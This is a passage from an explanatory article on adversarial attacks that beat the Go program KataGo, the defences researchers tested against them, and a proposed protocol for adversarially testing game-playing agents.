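| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 search iterations. Ten million iterations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of the program AlphaZero. This opponent won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when AlphaZero used 800 iterations.

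More search helps because a program that looks far enough ahead will reach the capture itself. But the search still uses the network to evaluate positions and to choose which moves to examine. If the capture lies beyond the positions it reaches, the search repeats the network's mistake. This is probably why KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately with more search but still lost most games. The adversary used only 600 iterations per move and gained nothing from more, so it was not winning by looking further ahead.

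The adversary is also bad at ordinary Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. He had a slight advantage because the adversary planned as if he would play like KataGo. Other amateurs have beaten it too.

People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 iterations per move. Other players have since used the trick against several more programs.

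The trained adversary transferred poorly, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People who understood its strategy could adapt it to new opponents much better. Keeping a network secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can study a similar public one.

### Repairs and new attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a ring already forming, and later raised that share. The original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. The first column of the table shows how often existing adversaries won at various search budgets, and the other columns show the results of the new ones.

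| Defence | Existing adversary | New adversary, 4,096 iterations | New adversary, 65,536 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions | 0% | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 59% | 42% |
| Different network architecture | 2.5% | not reported | 78% |

The new adversary in the first row trained with 9% of the computation used for the defended network. Tseng and colleagues also found a way to attack an earlier defended version without a ring. The attack got KataGo to give away two stones, then used Go's rule against repeating a position to stop KataGo from recapturing. It won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 iterations, but worked less well against deeper search.

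In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had met, but the final adversary still found a variant of the attack that worked. Human players would find the differences between these variants minor. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo in ordinary play, since the final version lost 66% of its games to the original when both used the same amount of search.

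KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the weakness might come from its *convolutional* network. Such a network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, so it might evaluate whether a group of stones is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a *transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it had the same weakness. It was also a weaker player, reaching the level of top humans only with about 32,768 iterations. Since the architecture does not explain the weakness, they suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom form these rings, so it gets little training on them.

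A designer could train against a much larger variety of attacks, but finding them takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for varied situations in which a policy fails, without training an adversary. The designer would still have to check whether an opponent could create those situations.

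In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in its 20-second time limit. By these accounts, he won through careful territorial play and a well-timed fight, so the match provides little evidence about whether the ring attack still works. Shin said he was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with the same head start.

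### When rare positions matter

KataGo loses in positions that ordinary play almost never reaches. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Average strength is the more useful measure for someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games.

How often a position arises depends on the opponent. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) notes that large rings are rare in human games but that a player can create them reliably with a simple strategy. Similarly, drivers can choose to cut in front of the careful self-driving car, even if this is rare in ordinary traffic. An agent's designer can ignore rare failures only if they do little harm or nobody would benefit from causing them.

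A long record of ordinary use is also weak evidence that an agent has no such failures. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. They acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The poker results suggest that the problem extends beyond Go, although the poker programs had a different flaw, caused by simplifying the game.

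### A test protocol

The designer should freeze the agent, along with any rules that filter its moves, then train opponents against that exact version. After any repair, the designer needs to train new opponents. Tseng and colleagues found that fine-tuning the original ring adversary raised its win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defence.

The tests should cover several search budgets, including no search and the budget the agent will have when deployed. If the agent's losses fall quickly as it searches more, extra computation may be a practical defence. Tseng and colleagues suggest comparing this improvement with how much the extra search helps the agent against a fixed copy of itself. By this standard, none of their defended programs used search efficiently against the strongest adversaries.

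The designer should also vary what the opponent can see. One opponent might get only records of past moves, another might be able to query the policy, and a third might see the agent's current plan before replying. This access can change the result. When KataGo used eight search iterations, the adversary that tricked it into passing won 15% of games when it consulted only KataGo's network and 88% when it also simulated KataGo's search. If the agent randomises, the designer can run separate tests with the random seed hidden and revealed.

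Testers should report the worst result beside the average, along with how much computation the attack took. For the May 2024 version of KataGo, they could report that the program is superhuman in ordinary play but loses 75% of games at 4,096 iterations to an adversary trained with 9% as much computation as KataGo. They can also check whether a weaker player beats the adversary. If one does, the adversary has probably found a specific weakness and is not simply a better player. Tseng and colleagues also ask whether a person of ordinary skill would have avoided the losing mistake. In the Go attacks, amateurs could do so almost every time.

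If the agent passes, the designer knows only that these particular opponents failed. One of Tseng and colleagues' adversaries won 4% of games against the nine-round defence at 4,096 iterations, while another won 59% against the same program with the same search. Small samples add more doubt, because an agent that wins 50 games out of 50 could still have nearly a 6% chance of losing each game, at the 95% confidence level. A pass is also weak evidence of how the agent would do against an opponent with more computation or better access, or how it would do if it keeps learning after the test.

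Testing against an exact best response removes doubt about whether the opponent was good enough, but only for the game the designer analysed. One poker program lost 0.09 big blinds per hand to an exact best response limited to a few bet sizes, but at least 2.4 per hand when its opponent could use other sizes.
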